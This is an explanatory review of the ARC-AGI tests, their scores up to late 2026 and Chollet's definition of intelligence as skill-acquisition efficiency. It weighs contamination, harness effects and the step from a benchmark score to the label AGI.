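# Whether ARC-AGI scores can justify calling a language model AGI

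## The ARC-AGI tests, their scores, and the argument from score to label

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, though definitions differ. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI) is a series of three tests. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he set up with Mike Knoop, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. The Foundation also verifies scores and runs a yearly competition with cash prizes.

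Most of the public interest in these tests is in how large language models do on them. A large language model is a program that a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has trained on enormous amounts of text. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 0% on the public puzzles of the first version. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, came within a tenth of a point of full marks on the third version in September 2026, and people publicly disputed whether getting nearly everything right on a test with "AGI" in its name makes a model AGI. The Foundation said in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model was meaningful progress, but that the score did not prove it was AGI.

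### The grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually consists of two to five pairs of grids. Each grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, and the same unstated rule turns the input into the output in every pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule and use it to produce the output for a new input grid.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, describes a task with only two example pairs. The input grids contain red line segments, and the output grids keep these segments and surround them with light-blue diamonds. Because the red cells don't change, a solver can infer that the rule adds something. Each diamond is symmetrical about its red segment. The solver then needs a rule for the diamonds' size that fits every segment in both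 pairs. Finally, the solver draws the diamonds cell by cell on a test grid whose segments are in other places. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

The next task has a different rule, so the diamonds don't help with it. Each task gives only two or three examples, far too few for a method that needs thousands to find a pattern. Chollet meant the format to prevent solvers from relying on memory or large-scale statistics, which were language models' greatest strengths.

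Every puzzle requires some prior knowledge. Psychologists call what a person or system knows before meeting a task its priors, and the ARC-AGI tests are supposed to need only Core Knowledge priors. These are basic notions that all people seem to share and that children typically have before the age of four: that objects hold together and still exist when hidden, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that small collections can be counted, and that some things move in pursuit of a goal. They don't include language or facts about the world. The restriction is meant to allow a fair comparison between people and machines. If both need only these notions, a gap between their scores should reflect how well they learn, and schooling or a large amount of training text should matter little.

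ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and the ten colours. What changed was the reasoning, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, explain. Many of the older tasks came down to one transformation, such as "objects fall down", and people often saw the answer at once. The newer tasks combine rules, in roughly four ways:

- Several rules apply together. In one task the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and put each one into the hole that has its shape.
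- Steps depend on earlier steps. The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each follows from where the last one went, so there is no way to jump to the end.
- Context decides how a rule applies. Shapes go in a stack at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outline settles whether it is the left side or the right.
- The task defines its own symbols. Coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key: a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

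People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper on the third version. Chollet and colleagues had earlier reported an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

The Foundation often states that humans score 100%. It tested candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on 407 members of the public and kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. So some ordinary people can solve each task, but an ordinary person can't necessarily solve them all. Vahdati and colleagues give the average individual's score as 60%.

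### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the paired grids with small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action (five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell), and many games use fewer. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the player must finish one to reach the next.

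Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. In its prompt, the Foundation essentially tells language models that they are playing a game, should try to win it, and should reply with an action. A player has to press something and watch which cells change.

One of the games, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer sees only coloured cells. Pressing a key moves one block of cells, presumably the player's piece, and some other cells turn out to be walls. The guards are harder to work out because the player learns what they do only by meeting one. The patrols move as turns pass, so the player has to time the route as well as choose its direction. ARC Prize followed GPT-6 Astra through this game in a special set-up that let the model write and run programs. Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, then one for combat, then one that modelled the patrols, and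 used another script to compare its predictions with the screen.

The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones, so a player who reached level four by luck would probably get no further. The designers also tested levels with automatic players that pressed keys at random and, except for tutorials, accepted a level only if such a player would solve it less than once in 10,000 tries. They kept the Core Knowledge restriction and extended it to rule out numerals, letters, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

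*ARC-AGI-3* divides the skills the games require into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Only modelling, which means turning observations into a rule that predicts new cases, carries over directly from the grid puzzles. In those puzzles, the test-taker has all the evidence from the start and knows what to produce, but in a game it must gather evidence and decide what goal to pursue.

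The scoring also differs, since answers to grid puzzles are marked right or wrong, while a game score depends on how many actions the player took on each level compared with a human baseline. Winning by long trial and error therefore scores low, and a player that finishes every level in as few actions as the baseline scores 100%. For each game, the Foundation watched ten members of the public play it for the first time and required that at least two complete every level.

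### Who gets to see the tasks

A test measures learning poorly if the test-taker has already seen the answers, so the Foundation divides its tasks into sets with different degrees of secrecy. Anyone can download the public tasks, which for ARC-AGI-1 include 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for practice evaluation. Another 100 tasks make up the private set. Entrants in the yearly competition submit their programs to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, where the programs run on the private tasks without an internet connection.

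Commercial language models cannot be tested under that arrangement, because they run on their makers' computers and the Foundation has to send them the tasks. In 2024 the Foundation introduced a semi-private set of another 100 tasks for this purpose. These tasks are unpublished, but they have passed through company servers, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they could leak this way. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and its rivals come from semi-private tasks.

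ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. The Foundation sorted them so that people find the two sets equally hard, to within one percentage point, so a score on one set helps predict a score on the other. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, and the Foundation shares the private ones with very few partners. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practice on the public games should help less than practice on the public puzzles did.

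### The scores since 2020

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a brute-force search through possible programs. In 2024, a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but could not win because it chose not to publish its code. Both 2024 teams used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the example pairs of each task before the model answers.

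Weeks after that competition closed, OpenAI's o3 scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000 and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. o3 was an early reasoning model, a language model that writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Models did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, where none had scored above 3% as of May 2025, a level the test's designers regard as noise. By the end of the year ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 24% for the competition winner.

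AI systems took about five years to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-1 but only a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best AI score of 0.26% on the day of release, and an April version of the technical paper reports a top score of 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September.

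Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, in the results of 4 December 2026, an entrant called Fields Model solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and Tufa Labs won the games contest with a score of 72.56%.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | – | – | Chollet and colleagues |
| Nov 2024 | Competition winner (the ARChitects) | 53.5% | – | – | Chollet and colleagues |
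| Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3, preview | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing | – | – | ARC Prize |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3, public release | 53.0% | 3.0% | – | Chollet and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | ARC Prize |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | 84.6% | – | Vahdati and colleagues |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% | ARC Prize |
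| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% | ARC Prize |
| 2 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | ARC Prize |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | ARC Prize |
| 4 Dec 2026 | Competition winners | – | 91.25% | 72.56% | Faisal |

The scores in the ARC-AGI-3 column are not all directly comparable, because they come from different harnesses. A language model needs a harness to play a game; this is the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two that the Foundation uses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that July's 7.78% came from the Standard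 harness and September's near-perfect score from the Provider Adapter. GPT-6.2 also used the Provider Adapter for its 100%. The change of harness therefore explains part of the rise since July, but not all of it, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

### From the score to the label

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI is meant to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is Chollet's definition of intelligence and means, roughly, how much new skill a system gains relative to the knowledge and experience it uses. ARC-AGI-1 partly failed to measure this. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries from the 2020 competition, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one entry, mostly by brute-force search. A brute-force program generates many candidate rules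 and keeps those that reproduce the example pairs, so its success depends on computing power and it learns very little. Nearly half the tasks could therefore be solved with hardly any skill-acquisition efficiency.

Validity also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The same 98.5% score may be excellent evidence that a model can solve grid puzzles but poor evidence that it could learn to run a hospital ward. Calling the model AGI is about the most ambitious conclusion one could draw from the score.

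The Foundation has at times come close to drawing the connection itself. While the third version was still in preparation, it wrote in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page about the project, that the time to declare AGI would come once an artificial system matched the learning efficiency of humans. Its technical paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Then came GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that by this measure the model had passed human parity. Someone who puts those statements side by side could reasonably think that AGI arrived in September 2026. Written out, the inference has five premises:

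1. The tasks were new to the model.
2. It learned them as efficiently as people do.
3. The score is the model's own.
4. A system that learns these tasks so efficiently can learn any skill a human can.
5. That ability is what "AGI" means.

Therefore the model is AGI.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept the conclusion. Under the Foundation's definition, the premise about "any skill" has to be slightly stronger than it looks, because the system must also learn each skill as efficiently as a person would. A model that could master carpentry only after ten thousand failed attempts at building a table would not qualify.

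Novelty comes first because the rest depends on it. If a model trained on millions of puzzles much like the ones in the test, it may have had little left to learn when the test began, and the number of moves it needed would not measure how fast it learns. Efficiency depends on which resource is counted. The Foundation counts moves in the game, but a learner also uses electricity, money and training text. The score may not be the model's alone, because people write the harness, and a clever enough harness could do part of the learning for the model.

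Those three premises concern what happened during the test, so one could in principle check them with better records or experiments. The step to "any skill a human can" is different because it generalizes from a few dozen small games to surgery, friendship, farming and law. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees with the argument at this step, pointing out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. No experiment can settle what "AGI" means, since two people may agree on everything GPT-6.2 can do and still disagree about the word.

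The Foundation denies that a perfect score would be "proof of achieving AGI". That is a modest denial, since proof in this sense needs every premise to be true, and small doubts add up. If someone is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

Evidence is a lower bar. A score counts as evidence for AGI if it is more likely to come from a system that is AGI than from one that is not, and the standard rule for updating a belief gives the strength of that evidence:

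odds after the score = odds before × P(score if AGI) ÷ P(score if not AGI)

A system that could learn any human skill would almost certainly do well on these games, so the upper probability is close to 1. How much a high score raises the odds of AGI therefore depends almost entirely on the lower probability, that a system short of AGI would score as high. If half of such systems would, the score doubles the odds; if one in fifty would, it multiplies them by fifty. The doubts about the premises matter here because they describe ways such a system could get a high score: leaked tasks, heavy practice on similar tasks, a harness that handles much of the problem-solving, or a real ability to learn that does not extend beyond small abstract games.

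For the older versions, the lower probability is clearly not small. The preview of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The public release, a somewhat different model, scored 53% on the same test and, five months after the preview, 3% on harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-2 is now in a similar position, because Fields Model, a program built for the competition, solved over 90% of its private tasks. The gap between competition entries and general-purpose models is wider on the games, where the best entry has scored 72.56% and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.2 has scored 100%.

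## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

The ARC-AGI tests are based on a definition of intelligence that Chollet, then an engineer at Google and the creator of the neural network library Keras, published in November 2019. *On the Measure of Intelligence* contained both the definition and the tests' first grid puzzles. Any weakness in the definition also weakens the conclusions people draw from the scores.

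### Why skill is a poor guide to intelligence

AI researchers have mostly compared machines with people by giving both the same task and seeing which does better. Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's score on any fixed task without making it better at learning anything else, either by building in rules that people worked out beforehand or by letting it practise for as long as it takes.

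Chess is the standard example. Someone who plays chess well probably has some general ability, because nobody is born knowing the game and everyone has limited time to practise. The player must have learned it using memory, reasoning and planning that are also useful for other things. In the 1970s some AI researchers expected a champion chess program to need the same abilities, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them. Its engineers gave it rules for judging positions and enough hardware to search about 200 million positions a second. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

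Practice can substitute for learning ability just as well. A program could store an enormous number of chess positions, each with a good move, and in a new position copy the move from the most similar stored one. With enough positions, it would play well while doing little more than looking up moves.

Chollet accepted skill tests as a way to measure performance on a particular task. If a post office wants a machine to read postcodes, the error rate on postcodes is the right thing to measure. But that score is a poor guide to what the machine could do with a different task, because a fast learner with little practice and a slow learner with a lot of practice can get the same score.

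Chollet also placed his view between two older pictures of the mind. In one, which he associated with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, intelligence is a collection of special-purpose abilities, so a machine becomes intelligent as people add more of them. In the other, the mind starts out almost blank and learns from experience. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a child's brain might be like a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Chollet thought that people fit neither picture, because they are born with some knowledge but can also learn skills that evolution never prepared them for, such as driving. A fair measure would therefore have to account for both what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had.

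### How far a system can generalise

To generalise is to cope with situations that differ from the ones already met. Chollet distinguished several degrees:

- No generalisation. A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position never meets anything new.
- Local generalisation. The system handles new cases of a familiar kind after seeing a dense sample of them. A program trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs can sort a photograph it has never seen.
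- Broad generalisation. The system copes with a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee. One example is a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee, a test that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed.
- Extreme generalisation. The system takes on entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. Chollet's only examples were people and possibly some other animals.

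In 2019 Chollet placed almost all working AI at the local level of his scale of generalisation. Researchers still use the scale to describe how demanding their own tests are. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes small artificial worlds built from combinations of rules, some of which the experimenters keep out of training. It classes test levels L0 to L2 as local generalisation and L3 as only a small step towards broad generalisation.

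A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. Suppose a programmer studies a hundred secret grid puzzles and writes a separate routine for each. The puzzles are new to the finished program in the narrow sense that it has never run on them, but the programmer did all the generalising. Chollet called the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met "developer-aware generalisation", and he argued that tests should measure this kind of generalisation. ARC-AGI therefore includes tasks that outsiders never see.

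### The formula

Chollet's formula makes skill-acquisition efficiency precise. It averages over a range of tasks, which he called the system's scope, and gives more credit for tasks that lie further from the system's experience. In words:

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

In symbols, with some subscripts left out:

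I = Avg [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD ÷ (P + E)]

Chollet used algorithmic complexity to give these terms a common unit. The complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s given t as input, so it measures how much of the information in s is missing from t.

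Now let Sol be the shortest program that performs the task well enough during the test. The terms are then as follows:

- GD, generalisation difficulty, is H(Sol | TrainSol) ÷ H(Sol), where TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If that program already copes with the test, GD is close to 0. If it is no help at all, GD is 1.
- P, priors, is [H(Sol) − H(Sol | start)] ÷ H(Sol), where "start" is the system before any training on the task. It is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
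- E, experience, is the useful information in the training data. At each step it is the amount by which new data shortens the missing part of the solution, given what the system has learned so far. The steps are added up and divided by H(Sol), so data that only repeats what the system has absorbed adds nothing.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is a weight that makes skills at different tasks comparable. Their product is the value of the skill. Whoever does the measuring has to choose both.
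- C is a curriculum, meaning a particular sequence of training experiences, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.

If GD is zero, the result is zero however well the system performs, so the noughts-and-crosses program scores zero. Extra priors or practice increase the denominator and lower the result. ARC Prize's later *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) puts the idea more loosely, describing intelligence as a conversion ratio between information from the environment and behaviour. The scoring of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* measures the effort of learning only by the number of actions taken.

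In a hypothetical example, two systems learn the same task to the same level, and the task's generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.1, so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2.0. The second starts with priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 1.2, so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.3 + 1.2) = 0.4. An ordinary skill test would give them equal marks, but by Chollet's measure the first is five times as intelligent on this task. The second system's experience can exceed 1, the value for the whole solution, because useful data that the system fails to absorb counts again when it reappears.

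The toy case fixes one task, one level of skill, one curriculum for each system, and the same difficulty for both. Real systems reach different levels by different routes. If one stops at 70% while the other slowly climbs to 95%, the comparison depends on where the evaluator sets θ. Over several tasks it also depends on the weights, since one system may learn mazes faster and the other may learn counting faster. Difficulty can also differ between systems, because in the developer-aware version of GD the shortest program also receives the system's starting state as input. Finally, the toy case supplies the values of priors and experience. Working these out for a commercial language model would require knowing what was in its training data and how much of it was relevant to the task.

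### Why nobody can calculate it

Better records wouldn't be enough, because no general method exists for finding the complexity of a string. Suppose a program could find the complexity of any string. A short extra routine could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. The whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of that length can print. So no program can find the complexity of every string. People can find short programs for a string, and perhaps shorter ones, but in general they can't tell when they have found the shortest.

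Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable method can even keep its estimates within a fixed distance of the true complexity. He also objects that complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but Chollet's terms are ratios, and adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. Gurevich takes a task where H(Sol | TrainSol) is 1 and H(Sol) is 100, so GD is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million higher, GD becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from trivially easy to almost as hard as possible.

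The choice of language affects the full formula even more. Say priors and experience together cover 99 of the 100 units. In the first language, the result is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.01. In the second, the numerator is almost 1 and the denominator is 99 ÷ 1,000,100, so the result is about 10,000. The absolute number is meaningless unless everyone agrees on a language. Comparisons between systems depend less on that choice. If two systems learn the same task and GD is the same for both, a uniform shift cancels out when one result is divided by the other, so the first system in the toy case would still score five times as high as the second. Real languages don't differ so uniformly, but the idea that one learner can be more efficient than another is still easier to defend than the idea of an exact score.

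Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve as inspiration but isn't important to Chollet's approach, which contains no theorems. That seems right, since the formula shows which things have to be counted and whether each one raises or lowers the result, but can't produce a figure for GPT-6.2 or a person.

One way to avoid the problem is to build tasks whose difficulty is known in advance. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* uses artificial worlds in which difficulty depends on how many rules the experimenters hold back and which ones, so they can at least quantify how far the test is from the training. The drawback is that the worlds are very simple and their designers know every rule.

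### Legg and Hutter's alternative

Twelve years earlier, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a formal measure that had no term for priors or practice. They summarized a number of expert definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment responds with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. A better agent would also keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

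Their measure adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there (at most 1), and K is again algorithmic complexity. The weight 2^(−K) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

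Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, would rank above it. So Legg and Hutter agree with Chollet that skill at one task isn't intelligence. They require success in far more environments, whereas Chollet asks how much knowledge and practice the skill required, and doesn't penalize narrow range within a task.

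Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Chollet's give very different scores to machines that rely on lookup tables. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table prepared beforehand. He thought it obvious that such a machine has no intelligence. Legg and Hutter would give a high score to a machine with a similar table that covered enough environments, since they write, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Chollet's developer-aware formula gives it zero, because the table contained the whole solution from the start and left nothing to generalise.

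Universal intelligence is no easier to calculate than Chollet's quantity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable and look for a practical approximation. An older, related test, the C-Test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, avoids this problem by using a computable version of complexity that also counts a program's running time. Its questions look like those in an IQ test, but each has a calculated complexity. Continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and a harder sequence has 14. ARC puzzles have no such figure, and their designers instead judge difficulty by how people and programs perform on them.

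### Objections to measuring efficiency

Many people who use AI would side with Legg and Hutter. A company that needs its contracts translated wants good translations, whether the model learned from a thousand documents or a trillion. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defends a version of this view with the example of a language model whose parameters are frozen. The model can no longer learn, but if it reliably solves problems of some kind, it still counts as intelligent in that domain. On this account, learning efficiency is an important dimension of intelligence, separate from how well a system performs now.

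Chollet answers that people can rely on performance alone only when they know the tasks in advance. Much of life consists of tasks nobody listed beforehand, and for those it is more useful to know how quickly a system can learn a new one. A perfect lookup table for every possible task would be an exception. It could do everything, so it seems a little odd to deny that it is intelligent. But a tester will only ever see a system handle a few dozen tasks and has to guess about the rest, and that guess depends heavily on whether the system worked out the answers or already had them. Someone can therefore agree with Legg and Hutter about what ultimately matters and still want to know how a model got its score.

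*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a philosophical review of several definitions, argues that if intelligence were learning efficiency, AI systems would already be far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. The review misreads Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power. His formula counts the information a system uses, so memorising hundreds of thousands of examples counts against a system's efficiency even when it does so quickly.

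The review's point about children is harder to dismiss. Children learn some things better than adults do, and the review infers that intelligence as Chollet defines it would decline with age. His formula does rate a child as more intelligent than an adult if the child reaches the same skill with the same practice but less knowledge. A defender could accept this and say that adults have more skill, which people often call intelligence, while children are better at acquiring it. This position is coherent, but it departs from how most people use the word "intelligence".

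The review also objects that learning doesn't proceed at a constant rate. One student may learn quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her near the end. Chollet's formula can rank their intelligence only after someone has chosen the skill threshold θ, and a different choice can reverse the order. There may be no further fact about which student is the better learner overall. A claim that an AGI learns "as efficiently as a human" therefore needs to specify a skill level, since a model could match people's efficiency in becoming a passable carpenter but be far less efficient than they are in becoming a master.

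Another common complaint is that Chollet's approach centres on humans. He built it around tasks that matter to people and the priors people are born with, and he said that tests should measure a specifically human-like form of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, and they accepted that humans might do badly on it. They thought people could exploit the structure of very simple environments, but that human brains are so specialised for human senses that some learning algorithms might score higher overall.

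Chollet saw this specialisation as a reason to give up on universality. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a scatter of dots, almost at a glance, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. The two problems look similar, but human perception helps only with the first. He argued that because even human intelligence is general only over a certain range of problems, any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that the human range is the one people can understand and use. Some researchers disagree. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* cites a 2026 proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to measure skill acquisition without using human cognition as the reference point.

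A human-centred scope is a serious limitation for a general science of intelligence. It matters less for the argument about AGI, because the Foundation's definition already refers to the skills that humans can acquire.

Evolution also complicates comparisons between people and machines. Babies are born with expectations about objects, space and other agents, shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection. Ignoring this would make people look more efficient at learning than they are, but nobody knows how to quantify it. Chollet responded by dividing innate human priors into three kinds. Reflexes and other details of the body are too specific to matter for artificial intelligence. Innate learning strategies, such as expecting causes to come before effects, are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure, so he saw no reason to correct for them. The third kind is innate knowledge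 about the world, which the Core Knowledge restriction is meant to equalise.

This is a practical and fairly good answer, but it fits awkwardly with the formula. P covers everything in the starting state that shortens the solution. In a grid puzzle, a built-in preference for symmetrical patterns might do that, whether one calls it knowledge or a learning strategy. The formula does settle one dispute, at least in principle. Some people compare training a language model on text with evolution, and ask why the model's trillions of words should count against it if a baby's inheritance from its ancestors doesn't count against the baby. Chollet's formula treats both the same way. It counts the information about the solution that evolution left in the baby or training left in the model, however long the process took. Nobody can say how much information that is for either of them.

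Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. He also asked for the opinion of Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Answering that would require evidence, beyond the formula itself, that systems which score well on the measure also do well at other things.

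### What Chollet claimed for ARC

Chollet offered ARC as a first attempt to measure intelligence by this definition. He couldn't calculate the terms of the formula, so he designed the test to control them. It restricts priors to Core Knowledge, limits experience by giving only a few examples, and controls generalisation difficulty by using hidden tasks that each have a new rule.

An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, with no adjustment for the priors and experience a model brings to them. If a developer trains a model on a million similar puzzles, its score goes up, but its intelligence in Chollet's sense falls because it used far more experience to get there. The score reflects intelligence by his definition only as long as the controls on priors and experience hold.

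He suggested that a program that solved ARC at a human level would let people program a computer by showing it a handful of examples, for a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like intelligence. Because the program would start from the same basic knowledge as people, it should also have roughly the same range of abilities. As evidence, he cited the fact that people's scores on intelligence tests, which ARC resembles, predict how well they do at many other mental tasks. *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that this correlation in people may not hold for machines, which can be far more specialised, and that researchers have already built an AI system specifically to solve IQ-test problems.

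Chollet acknowledged several weaknesses of the test in the 2019 paper. He had not established its validity, meaning its power to predict performance on anything else, and he proposed large studies on people to investigate it. He had no measure of how different the test tasks were from the training tasks. Because there were only a thousand tasks, some probably overlapped in concept, which might allow shortcuts that required no intelligence. He planned public competitions partly to find such shortcuts, and they appeared in 2020 in the form of brute-force programs. He was also unsure whether the tasks captured Core Knowledge correctly, and he thought the format was too rigid, since real problem-solving usually involves trying something and seeing what happens. The third version uses games to address this rigidity.

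Later critics have objected that the test is narrower than the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tying the definition too closely to one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring talent for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether good performance on prompted tasks is enough for intelligence.

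The 2019 definition was of intelligence, which comes in degrees and has no end point. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) extends it to AGI, described as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems it was neither designed nor trained for. The original paper did not claim that a high ARC score would identify such a system. Chollet called his expectations for a human-level ARC solver highly speculative and said they might be completely wrong. He compared them with AI pioneer Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in computer chess would lead to progress in broader abilities.

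## Whether the test tasks are new to the model

The argument that a high ARC-AGI score makes a model AGI assumes that the test tasks were new to the model. A task can fail to be new in three ways. First, the task may have leaked into the training data, so that the model can recall the answer. Second, the data may have contained a near copy, such as the same puzzle with the colours swapped or the grids rotated, so that the model only has to adjust an answer it remembers. Researchers call both of these contamination. Third, the model may have practised on so many tasks of the same kind that hardly any test task could differ much from all of them. The model then has little left to learn, even though it has no answer to recall.

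### How practice can use up a test

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple procedure by which a developer could prepare a model for puzzles that the developer has never seen:

1. The developer asks a language model to write new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A checker marks the answers. This is easy for grid puzzles, where every cell is either right or wrong. If the model wrote each rule as a short program, for instance, running that program would produce the correct output grid.
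4. The developer discards the failed attempts and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model writes and solves another batch, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to write or mark the tasks by hand, so the training cycle can cover millions of them. The model mostly learns methods for working with coloured grids, such as listing the objects, comparing their sizes and looking for symmetry.

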